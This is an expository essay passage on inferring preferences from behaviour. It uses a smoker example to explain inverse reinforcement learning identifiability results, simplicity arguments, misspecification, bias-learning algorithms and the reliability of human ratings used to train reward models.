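Suppose Ana can walk to work through a park by turning left or past the shop by turning right. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 10 for the park and 0 everywhere else. The extra terms add 9 to her reward when she enters the park and subtract 10 when she leaves it one step later. When she enters, the later loss is discounted to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the two cancel. The observer therefore can't tell from her route whether her rewards include these terms.

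For the partly random agents that economists and computer scientists both study, two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a potential term, so that term is the only ambiguity. Kang states this result, which goes back to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. These agents reveal more than agents that never take the worse action, because how often an agent takes the worse action shows how much worse it is.

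Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for all the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the observer uses the recovered rewards in the environment where he recovered them. Problems start when the environment changes. Suppose the observer has recorded the 9 as a reward for turning left, and roadworks then swap the two routes. Turning left now leads past the shop, so Ana no longer loses 10 for leaving the park. A navigation app with these rewards would send her past the shop for no good reason.

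Watching Ana after the roadworks would expose this error. In general, an observer can narrow down the reward function by combining evidence from several environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an earlier result that watching an ideal agent under every possible connection between actions and outcomes would reveal everything about the agent's reward function except its scale and zero point.

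Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming the reward for one action in every state. Kang shows that if the observer knows this reward, the discount rate and the effects of each action, the policy determines all the other rewards. For Ana, the obvious action to choose is doing nothing, but that is unpleasant for a smoker in withdrawal and comfortable for one who has just had a cigarette. An observer who set the reward for doing nothing to zero in both states could still predict her well in familiar surroundings, but might be wrong about what she would do if given a nicotine patch.

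### Ana's case in numbers

So far the observer has known how Ana turns her rewards into choices. Suppose he is unsure how much weight she gives to the future. Smoking a cigarette gives her 4 units of reward now, and not smoking gives her 0. She may be far-sighted, so that if she smokes she loses 3 units later and gives that loss its full weight. Or she may be short-sighted, so that she loses 6 units later but counts only half of the loss. In both cases she values the cigarette at $4 - 3 = 1$, so she smokes.

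If later harms matter as much as present pleasures, a far-sighted Ana gains 1 from each cigarette and a short-sighted Ana loses 2, so only the short-sighted Ana would be better off stopping. An observer who watched her smoke every day for twenty years would have no evidence about which Ana she is.

He could learn more by asking her on Sunday night to decide whether she will smoke on Monday. Both the pleasure and the cost are then in the future. A far-sighted Ana still values the cigarette at 1 and chooses to smoke. A short-sighted Ana halves both amounts, gets $2 - 3 = -1$, and chooses not to. Every night, Ana resolves to stop the next day, which seems to show that she is short-sighted.

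This conclusion assumes that her advance choices aren't the mistaken ones. Perhaps the cigarette costs her only 3 and she weighs that cost correctly, but when she isn't craving a cigarette she imagines only half the pleasure it will give her. Call this Ana forgetful. She makes the same two choices as the short-sighted Ana, but smoking is good for her:

| | Value when she lights up | Value the night before | Actual gain from smoking |
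|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Short-sighted | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Forgetful | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even knowing exactly how someone discounts the future isn't enough to infer what she wants. In their example, a person is thinking of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of $30$. She divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. Before she joins, the plan is worth $-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$. Once she has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, and she would rather go home.

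What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and doesn't join. All three have the same rewards and discount them the same way.

Skalse and Abate study versions of these three people who choose with some randomness. They prove that in nearly every environment, for any reward function, another one produces the same behaviour but makes a different policy best for someone who discounts consistently and gives the next step a different weight. For example, suppose the short-sighted Ana's pleasure from the cigarette falls by 2.5 to 1.5, and its later harm falls by 5 to 1. She counts only half of the harm, so the cigarette still seems worth $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ to her, but she would now gain 0.5 by smoking instead of losing 2. A choice she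 makes in advance doesn't always show which rewards she has either, because she may find making that choice rewarding in itself.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the observer can infer if he assumes nothing about how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's foresight, biases and blunders. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The short-sighted Ana and the forgetful Ana correspond to two compatible pairs.

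In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent called H that has two buttons, B(0) and B(1). H presses B(0) every turn until an outsider presses a third button, X. It then presses B(1) until someone presses X again, and so on. There are at least three ways to describe what H wants:

- H wants to press B(0), and X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery.
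- H wants to press B(1), and X frees it to do so, as if from tiresome social obligations.
- H always wants to press the button it is pressing, and X changes what it enjoys.

Since this is H's entire program, the observer has nothing more to discover about it. One reader objected that the framework doesn't apply to H at all, just as nobody asks what a pen wants when someone presses a button to retract its tip and it stops leaving marks. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially those people haven't examined, behave much like H. The reader seems to be right about H. But if the framework also doesn't apply to some human values, an instrumentalist has a problem, because instrumentalism needs there to be a fact about what people prefer.

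Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 gives the general result that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. The theorem also includes the claim, true by definition, that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads it to produce that policy. So Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, only the planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

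This matters to anyone who wants to act on Ana's behalf. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the difference between the most reward any policy could earn and what this policy earns. Let $D$ be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every policy has a regret of at least $D/2$ under some reward function. Suppose the best and worst policies differ by $D$ under some reward function. A policy in the lower half of this range has a regret of at least $D/2$. If the policy is in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, and the regret is again at least $D/2$. Someone who had to choose between helping Ana stop and keeping her supplied, with no idea what she wanted, could do no better in the worst case than toss a coin.

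### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores what the agent wants is a contrived explanation, and scientists routinely reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

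- The planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything. Ana wants nothing and smokes like a machine.
- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. Ana wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. Ana hates everything she does and always chooses what she hates most.

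Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the simplest. A short program can apply $p$ to $R$ to get $\pi$, and another short program can turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first of them, with $p_\pi$ for the planner that always produces $\pi$, this means that

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same holds for the other two, so all three are within $c$ of the simplest explanation there is.

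The true explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple, since it differs only by two minus signs. The planner $-p$ treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. If the truth is that Ana is short-sighted, the opposite explanation is that a cigarette is unpleasant for her now and beneficial later, but she always chooses as if the reverse were true. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they have opposite implications for whether to help her stop smoking.

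Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, but the planner that always produces $\pi$ runs about as fast as $\pi$ itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

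These arguments show that degenerate explanations are about as simple as any other. To show that simplicity favours them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation of human behaviour to be considerably more complex, which they offer as a conjecture. Their best argument is that a sensible planner has to include the exact strength of each bias. Besides the fact that people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, it must include why the effect was stronger for some goods than for others and how strong it is in each person. The conjecture seems plausible, but the mirror-image Ana is a problem even if it is false.

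In physics, rival explanations that make identical predictions are harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. Explanations of behaviour are different because someone may act on them. A reader of the post suggested that one machine might infer that people drink coffee by mistake, while another might infer that they are mistaken not to take heroin, since those who try it tend to want more. Both machines could predict behaviour perfectly well but would offer people very different help.

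### Does simplicity depend on the programming language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, but reply that their result holds in any language where a few basic operations are short: applying a planner to a reward function, reversing a sign, ignoring an input, and searching a list for the largest number. These operations are all short in ordinary programming languages. To design a special language that favours the right explanation, someone would already have to know which explanation is right.

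The size of $c$ is a more serious worry. A NeurIPS referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that $c$ could be large in the submitted version and asked for an upper limit. The later version still gives no number, and a language counts as reasonable if $c$ seems intuitively low enough. This matters because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times less likely than another. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that favouring simplicity would lead to a degenerate explanation, though the referee expected the central claim to hold anyway. The objection is much weaker against the mirror-image pair, which needs very few extra instructions in any ordinary language.

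### People do agree about mistakes

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, which may seem to count against the proofs. If a man walks into a glass door, nobody concludes that he wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can make such judgements. Their theorems apply to human observers as well as to machines, so people must be relying on assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. The principle of charity that Davidson and Lewis recommended is one such assumption.

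This agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even where people agree, we can infer only that they share an assumption. An algorithm could learn that assumption by asking people which actions are mistakes, but its programmer would first have to decide that their answers should count.

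Another NeurIPS referee remarked that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. That is a good reply if the aim is to imitate an expert driver, since any compatible pair reproduces the driving, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to imitate Ana.

The observer might do better by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls a bet from Bob. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be going by his confidence. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she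 called when those chances were high or low. But the engineer would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really stood for that. A brain has no such labels, so someone studying a human Alice would have to work out what her brain activity represented before using it to infer her goals.

The theorems apply only to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, which no sensible observer would do, so they are weaker than the slogan that humans have no values. An observer who assumes that Ana discounts the future too heavily but is otherwise rational can exclude the degenerate pairs and the mirror image at once, although this assumption will never be exactly right.

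### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard behavioural model before an observer relying on that model draws false conclusions about her rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the errors and found that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Their longer paper of the same year reports that the models tolerate some kinds of error, but that a small mistake about how much someone discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can ruin the inference.

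Potential terms help to explain this. Suppose Ana's $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the observer assumes that it is 0.98. Some of the reward functions that fit her behaviour on his assumption include a term $0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ can be as large as he likes. For Ana, this term doesn't cancel completely and leaves $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, he attributes to Ana a 10-unit dislike of entering it, whereas smoking and not smoking differed by only 1 unit in the numerical example.

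These are worst-case results, and a particular wrong model may cause smaller errors in practice. But they show that an observer can't assume a nearly correct model of Ana will give him nearly correct rewards.

### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

An observer can have trouble predicting what an agent will do in a new environment, even if the agent makes no mistakes and has a goal the observer can measure. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for an agent that maximises a known utility according to its own model of how the world works. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

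In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit everything the system has seen and done, but they recommend different treatments for these patients. The observer can conclude only that the advantage the system assigns to one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. This range includes zero, so he can't rule out either choice.

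An observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out a decision in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible, and it is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. But if the observer knows only that something about certain variables has changed, past behaviour rules out nothing. Past behaviour also never shows whether the agent regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that it would expect the same result for someone from a different group.

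All these bounds assume that the observer can see the agent's utility. If the agent is pursuing something other than what the observer measures, and he knows nothing about how the two are related, he can't predict its choices in a new environment at all. He is in that position with Ana, because he can count her cigarettes but can't see what they are worth to her.

### Agents that are still learning

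One reader of Armstrong's post suggested assuming that people learn, which is a weaker assumption than full rationality. A small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket might at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. An observer who assumes only that she improves with practice can reasonably conclude that she prefers the cupcake and treat her early choices as mistakes.

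In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove how well an observer can infer someone's preferences while she is still learning what is best for her. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, who may choose badly to begin with but whose average shortfall from the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. An observer who sees her actions but not her rewards can find out which action is best for her by guessing, at each step, that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she did last and 0 for everything else. If her total shortfall after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, someone who acted on his guesses would fall short by at most $1 + f(T)$. When there are several states, he does the same for each one, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

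However, he can't recover the full reward function. Suppose the learner takes the same action every time. That action might give her a reward of 1 and every other action 0, or all the actions might be equally good, in which case she has no regret whatever she does. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so for any method of guessing the rewards, there is a case in which the errors keep adding up at a constant rate. If Ana were a no-regret learner who had settled on smoking, the observer could conclude that nothing else was better for her, but he couldn't tell whether giving up would be a large loss or none. He would need to know that before deciding, for instance, how much a tobacco tax harmed her.

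An agent that keeps making random errors reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule, with estimates of her rewards that become accurate over time. In the simplest case, with a single state, the observer can work backwards from how often she takes each action:

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

If Ana smoked on 73% of occasions and $\theta$ were 1, smoking would be worth about 1 unit more to her than not smoking. The observer can recover all her rewards this way, apart from the zero point. But he has to know $\theta$, since the same 73% would imply a difference of about 2 units if $\theta$ were $\tfrac12$. He also has to assume that when Ana doesn't smoke, she is choosing imprecisely rather than trying to stop.

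Learning is a more believable assumption than perfect rationality, but it is still a normative assumption, because it rules out lasting mistakes. That seems reasonable for the child, who finds out straight away what a cricket tastes like, but much less so for a smoker like Ana. In the model, the learner receives the reward for each action before she chooses the next one, whereas Ana may have to wait thirty years to find out how her cigarettes have harmed her. An observer who assumed that she had learned from experience would take twenty years of smoking as proof that smoking was best for her.

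## Tests of algorithms and data that are meant to capture human preferences

If an algorithm inferred from Ana's behaviour that she preferred to stop smoking, nobody could check this against her true preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people doesn't solve the problem, because researchers who were wrong about how biases affect people's answers would stay wrong about what those people want. Chan and others therefore test algorithms on simulated people. The experimenter writes a reward function, adds a planner with a known bias, and shows the algorithm only the resulting behaviour. The experimenter can then measure exactly how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones.

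If a method can't work out what a simple simulated agent wants, it will probably do no better with Ana. Success in such a test tells us less, because the experimenter chose which mistake the agent makes and has often given the algorithm a short list of possible mistakes that includes the right one.

### Noisy choice and repeated mistakes

Most of these algorithms start from Boltzmann rationality, or noisy choice. For a choice between two options $X$ and $Y$ with values $V(X)$ and $V(Y)$, its exponential rule becomes

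$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(V(X) - V(Y))}}.$$

As before, $\theta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option, and at 0 she might as well toss a coin.

The model allows for mistakes but assumes they are random. Suppose a cigarette is really worth $-2$ to Ana, but she is short-sighted and it feels like $+1$ when she lights up. With $\theta = 1$, she smokes on 73% of occasions. An observer who assumes that she weighs the consequences correctly, apart from random slips, will conclude that smoking is worth $+1$ to her. At the true value of $-2$, the model predicts that she would smoke on only 12% of occasions, so each month of data makes the true value look less likely. More data averages out random slips but not a bias that always pushes her the same way, which the model can only interpret as part of her preferences.

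*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes this point with a case almost identical to Ana's. A model might predict very well what a daily smoker who wants to quit will do and still be wrong about what she values.

This matters less when people's habitual choices are a good guide to what they want, as with drivers choosing routes. A driver who picks a slow road discovers the mistake the same day, whereas a smoker does not. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

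### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues tried to infer preferences and biases at the same time. Their simulated agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and she stops at the shop. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the shop, and reaches the café. Both may prefer the café overall but give an outcome $d$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kd)$, so that a doughnut becomes tempting when it is close. Alice doesn't foresee the temptation, like the naive people who thought of joining a gym, while Beth does, like the sophisticated ones.

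The algorithm assigns a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, according to how well the combination explains the agent's path. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts at two lunches and went to the café once, by the roundabout route. The algorithm put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

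Evans and colleagues then showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% of them thought that the agent preferred the café. They took this as support for the algorithm, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. The comparison also tests whether the algorithm reasons as people do, not whether it is right, and they list finding a better standard as a priority for later work. The algorithm could consider only the mistakes they had given it, which did not include forgetfulness like that of Ana, who underestimates at night how much she will enjoy a cigarette.

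To avoid drawing up such a list, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner, whatever its biases were, and then used the network to infer the rewards. One of their examples shows the risk of assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An assistant that blamed this on impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

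Because the impossibility proofs rule out doing this with no assumptions at all, they tried two. In one version, the algorithm first saw 7,000 examples in which it knew what the agent wanted. In the other, it started from a network that imitated a perfectly rational agent and adjusted from there. They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including procrastinators, overconfident agents and agents that choose noisily. To score each method, they planned the best route for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward that route earned:

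| How the algorithm modelled the agent | Share of the possible reward, averaged over 12 agents |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less well than an exact calculation. With an agent that made no mistakes, exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion was based on the networks of 2019 and may not hold for better ones.

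The last row of the table gives more lasting evidence, from a test in which Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids and measured how well each method predicted the agent's next moves. With the perfectly rational agent, the version that made neither assumption did best, predicting 72% of moves correctly. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, partly because several moves were often equally good. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

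### When irrational behaviour reveals more

It seems natural to expect that biases make a person's preferences harder to infer. Chan and colleagues expected this too, and found that it was often false if the algorithm had a correct model of the bias. They measured how much a policy $\pi$ reveals about the rewards $R$ by the drop in uncertainty,

$$I(R;\pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi),$$

where $H(R)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the rewards before seeing the policy and $H(R \mid \pi)$ is what remains afterwards. If an agent would act the same way whatever it wanted, the two are equal and its behaviour reveals nothing.

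Perfect rationality can make preferences harder to infer from behaviour. In one simulation, a car has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. An algorithm that had to pick the driver's preferences from four possible sets did no better than guessing with the first driver, but much better with the second. Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism, impatience and an exaggerated sense of control. Seven of them, at some strength, revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was modelled on loss aversion.

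Ana's inconsistency can be informative in the same way. If she were far-sighted and smoked, an observer could infer only that the harm was smaller to her than the pleasure. But if he knows that she counts anything in the future at half its value, her conflicting choices give him both a lower and an upper limit on the harm. She resolves at night not to smoke the next day, so the harm must be greater than the pleasure, and she smokes in the morning, so it must be less than twice the pleasure.

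But whoever infers the preferences has to know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had an algorithm treat biased agents as if their mistakes were random, its conclusions about what the agents wanted could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one farther away. The algorithm then infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to the agent as the large one.

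In many of the simulations, an algorithm with an approximately correct model of bias did much better than one that assumed noise. This was true even when the algorithm assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case proofs about small errors in discounting, but the simulations cover only a few simple environments, and neither the simulations nor the proofs show which kind of bias Ana has.

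### Learning from people who each know a part

More recent work tries to do without a model of the mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only how large each person's mistakes could be. For each demonstrator $k$, someone states a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. The algorithm then keeps every reward function $r$ for which

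$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, even if none of the demonstrators is any good.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and walked past the other 19. They scored each method by how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards, so a perfect inference would score zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method based on noisy choice hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and at any portal nearly all of them did the wrong thing.

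A repeat of the test used a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools and wrote a dummy command in place of the other four. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

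The method assumes a limit on how large people's mistakes are, rather than assuming what kind of mistakes they make. Limits that are too strict exclude the true rewards, and limits that are too loose exclude very little. A reward function that values everything equally always passes, because nobody can fall short under it. To avoid choosing that one, Kim and colleagues select the rewards that most favour the demonstrators over a policy they assume to be much worse. The method also depends on people making different mistakes, because twenty smokers who were all short-sighted in the same way wouldn't correct one another.

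### Human ratings as training data

Developers of language models also infer preferences from people's choices, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a language model's responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models usually rely on the noisy-choice formula.

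Lambert explains in *The Nature of Preferences* that this method assumes preferences exist, stay the same, and fit on a single scale. But someone who labels many examples in a row may change her standards as she goes, while the training treats each of her answers as independent of the rest.

A comparison also doesn't record why someone chose a response or how strongly they preferred it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. The 49% who did so meant different things by it: some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. The percentages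 are rough, since two people who sorted the answers independently agreed only moderately. Still, two raters who each consistently picked the response they considered more truthful could easily pick different ones.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the ratings express preferences at all. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues think that some raters do the same, and they sort responses into four kinds:

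- A non-attitude, where the rater has no preference and answers because someone asked.
- A constructed preference in Slovic's sense, which she forms while answering.
- A measurement artefact, where she has misread the response or misunderstood the scale.
- A genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

They would discard non-attitudes, ask again more carefully about constructed preferences, fix the task that produces artefacts, and train models on genuine preferences. They propose telling the four apart by checking whether a rater gives the same answer later, in different wording, in a different order, and on related questions. They acknowledge that none of these checks would catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

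They ran some of these checks on two existing datasets. One, PRISM, contains ratings of conversations with language models, given by the same 1,500 people whose written answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which someone had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. Both the prompt and the response were the same in only 65 of these. In the rest, the rater may have liked one response better. In PluriHarms, they compared three pairs of requests they judged equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical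 terms. Another pair is less convincing because, although both requests ask how to find weaknesses in an app, one rules out exploiting them and the other asks for detailed steps. A careful rater might well score them differently.

### Telling a missing preference from a weak one

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater scored the same response from the same model differently on separate occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the different scores. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. They called this a constructed preference because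 the answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

The rater was inconsistent in both cases, so her scores alone don't distinguish a missing preference from a constructed one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by judging whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They offer this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but they used the content to assign the categories, so we would expect the pattern anyway. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference could produce identical scores.

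Their method is a form of the charity that Davidson and Lewis recommended, because it relies on a view of what people can sensibly want. That view may be right about greetings. But a rater might prefer a warm greeting when she is chatting and a brief one when she is busy, and her scores would look just as erratic.

More repetition would help with part of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses $A$ over $B$ 75% of the time has a weak preference for $A$, and that a developer could reasonably train a model on it. Someone with no preference would presumably choose each about half the time. But it takes roughly 30 choices to distinguish 75% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and each of these cases has only a handful of scores. Even 30 choices couldn't distinguish a person who has no preference from one who is indifferent. To tell them apart, an experimenter could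 slightly improve one of the responses, as in the comparison between law and the clarinet, and see whether the rater now prefers it.

### What the filter removes

In *Position*, Ghafouri and colleagues report that when a developer removes inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful reverses for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests, and average ratings shift by 13.2 points out of 100.

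Their detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.2-point difference is between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one of them moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, they simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two together. They don't report how many verdicts would have changed if they had split the raters at random, though some would have with panels of five.

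A more serious problem is how they measured inconsistency here. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so they grouped the requests by theme, such as harm to children or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of her scores in random groups of the same size}}.$$

They read a ratio near 1 as a sign that her preferences on the theme are weak or absent. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues designed the dataset that way. They had a language model write versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then chose mostly borderline ones.

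For example, two themes might each have five requests, running from mild to severe. One rater gives 90 to everything about children and 30 to everything about privacy. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0 and she counts as perfectly consistent. A second rater gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes as the requests become more severe. Her scores vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is close to 1 and the filter may remove her, even though only she considered what each request involved.

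Nobody has shown how many of the removed raters were like her, but there is some evidence that the raters paid attention to severity. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between a request's intended harmfulness and its average rating. They also found that AI systems predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which would be hard to explain if each rater's departures from the average were mostly random.

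The filter also changes whose opinions count, because raters with high ratios tended to be more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a bias that unstable judgements introduce. It could equally be that people who judge requests one by one find more of them acceptable than people who react to the topic. If so, removing these raters would make a language model refuse more requests without making the preferences in its training data any more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting models.

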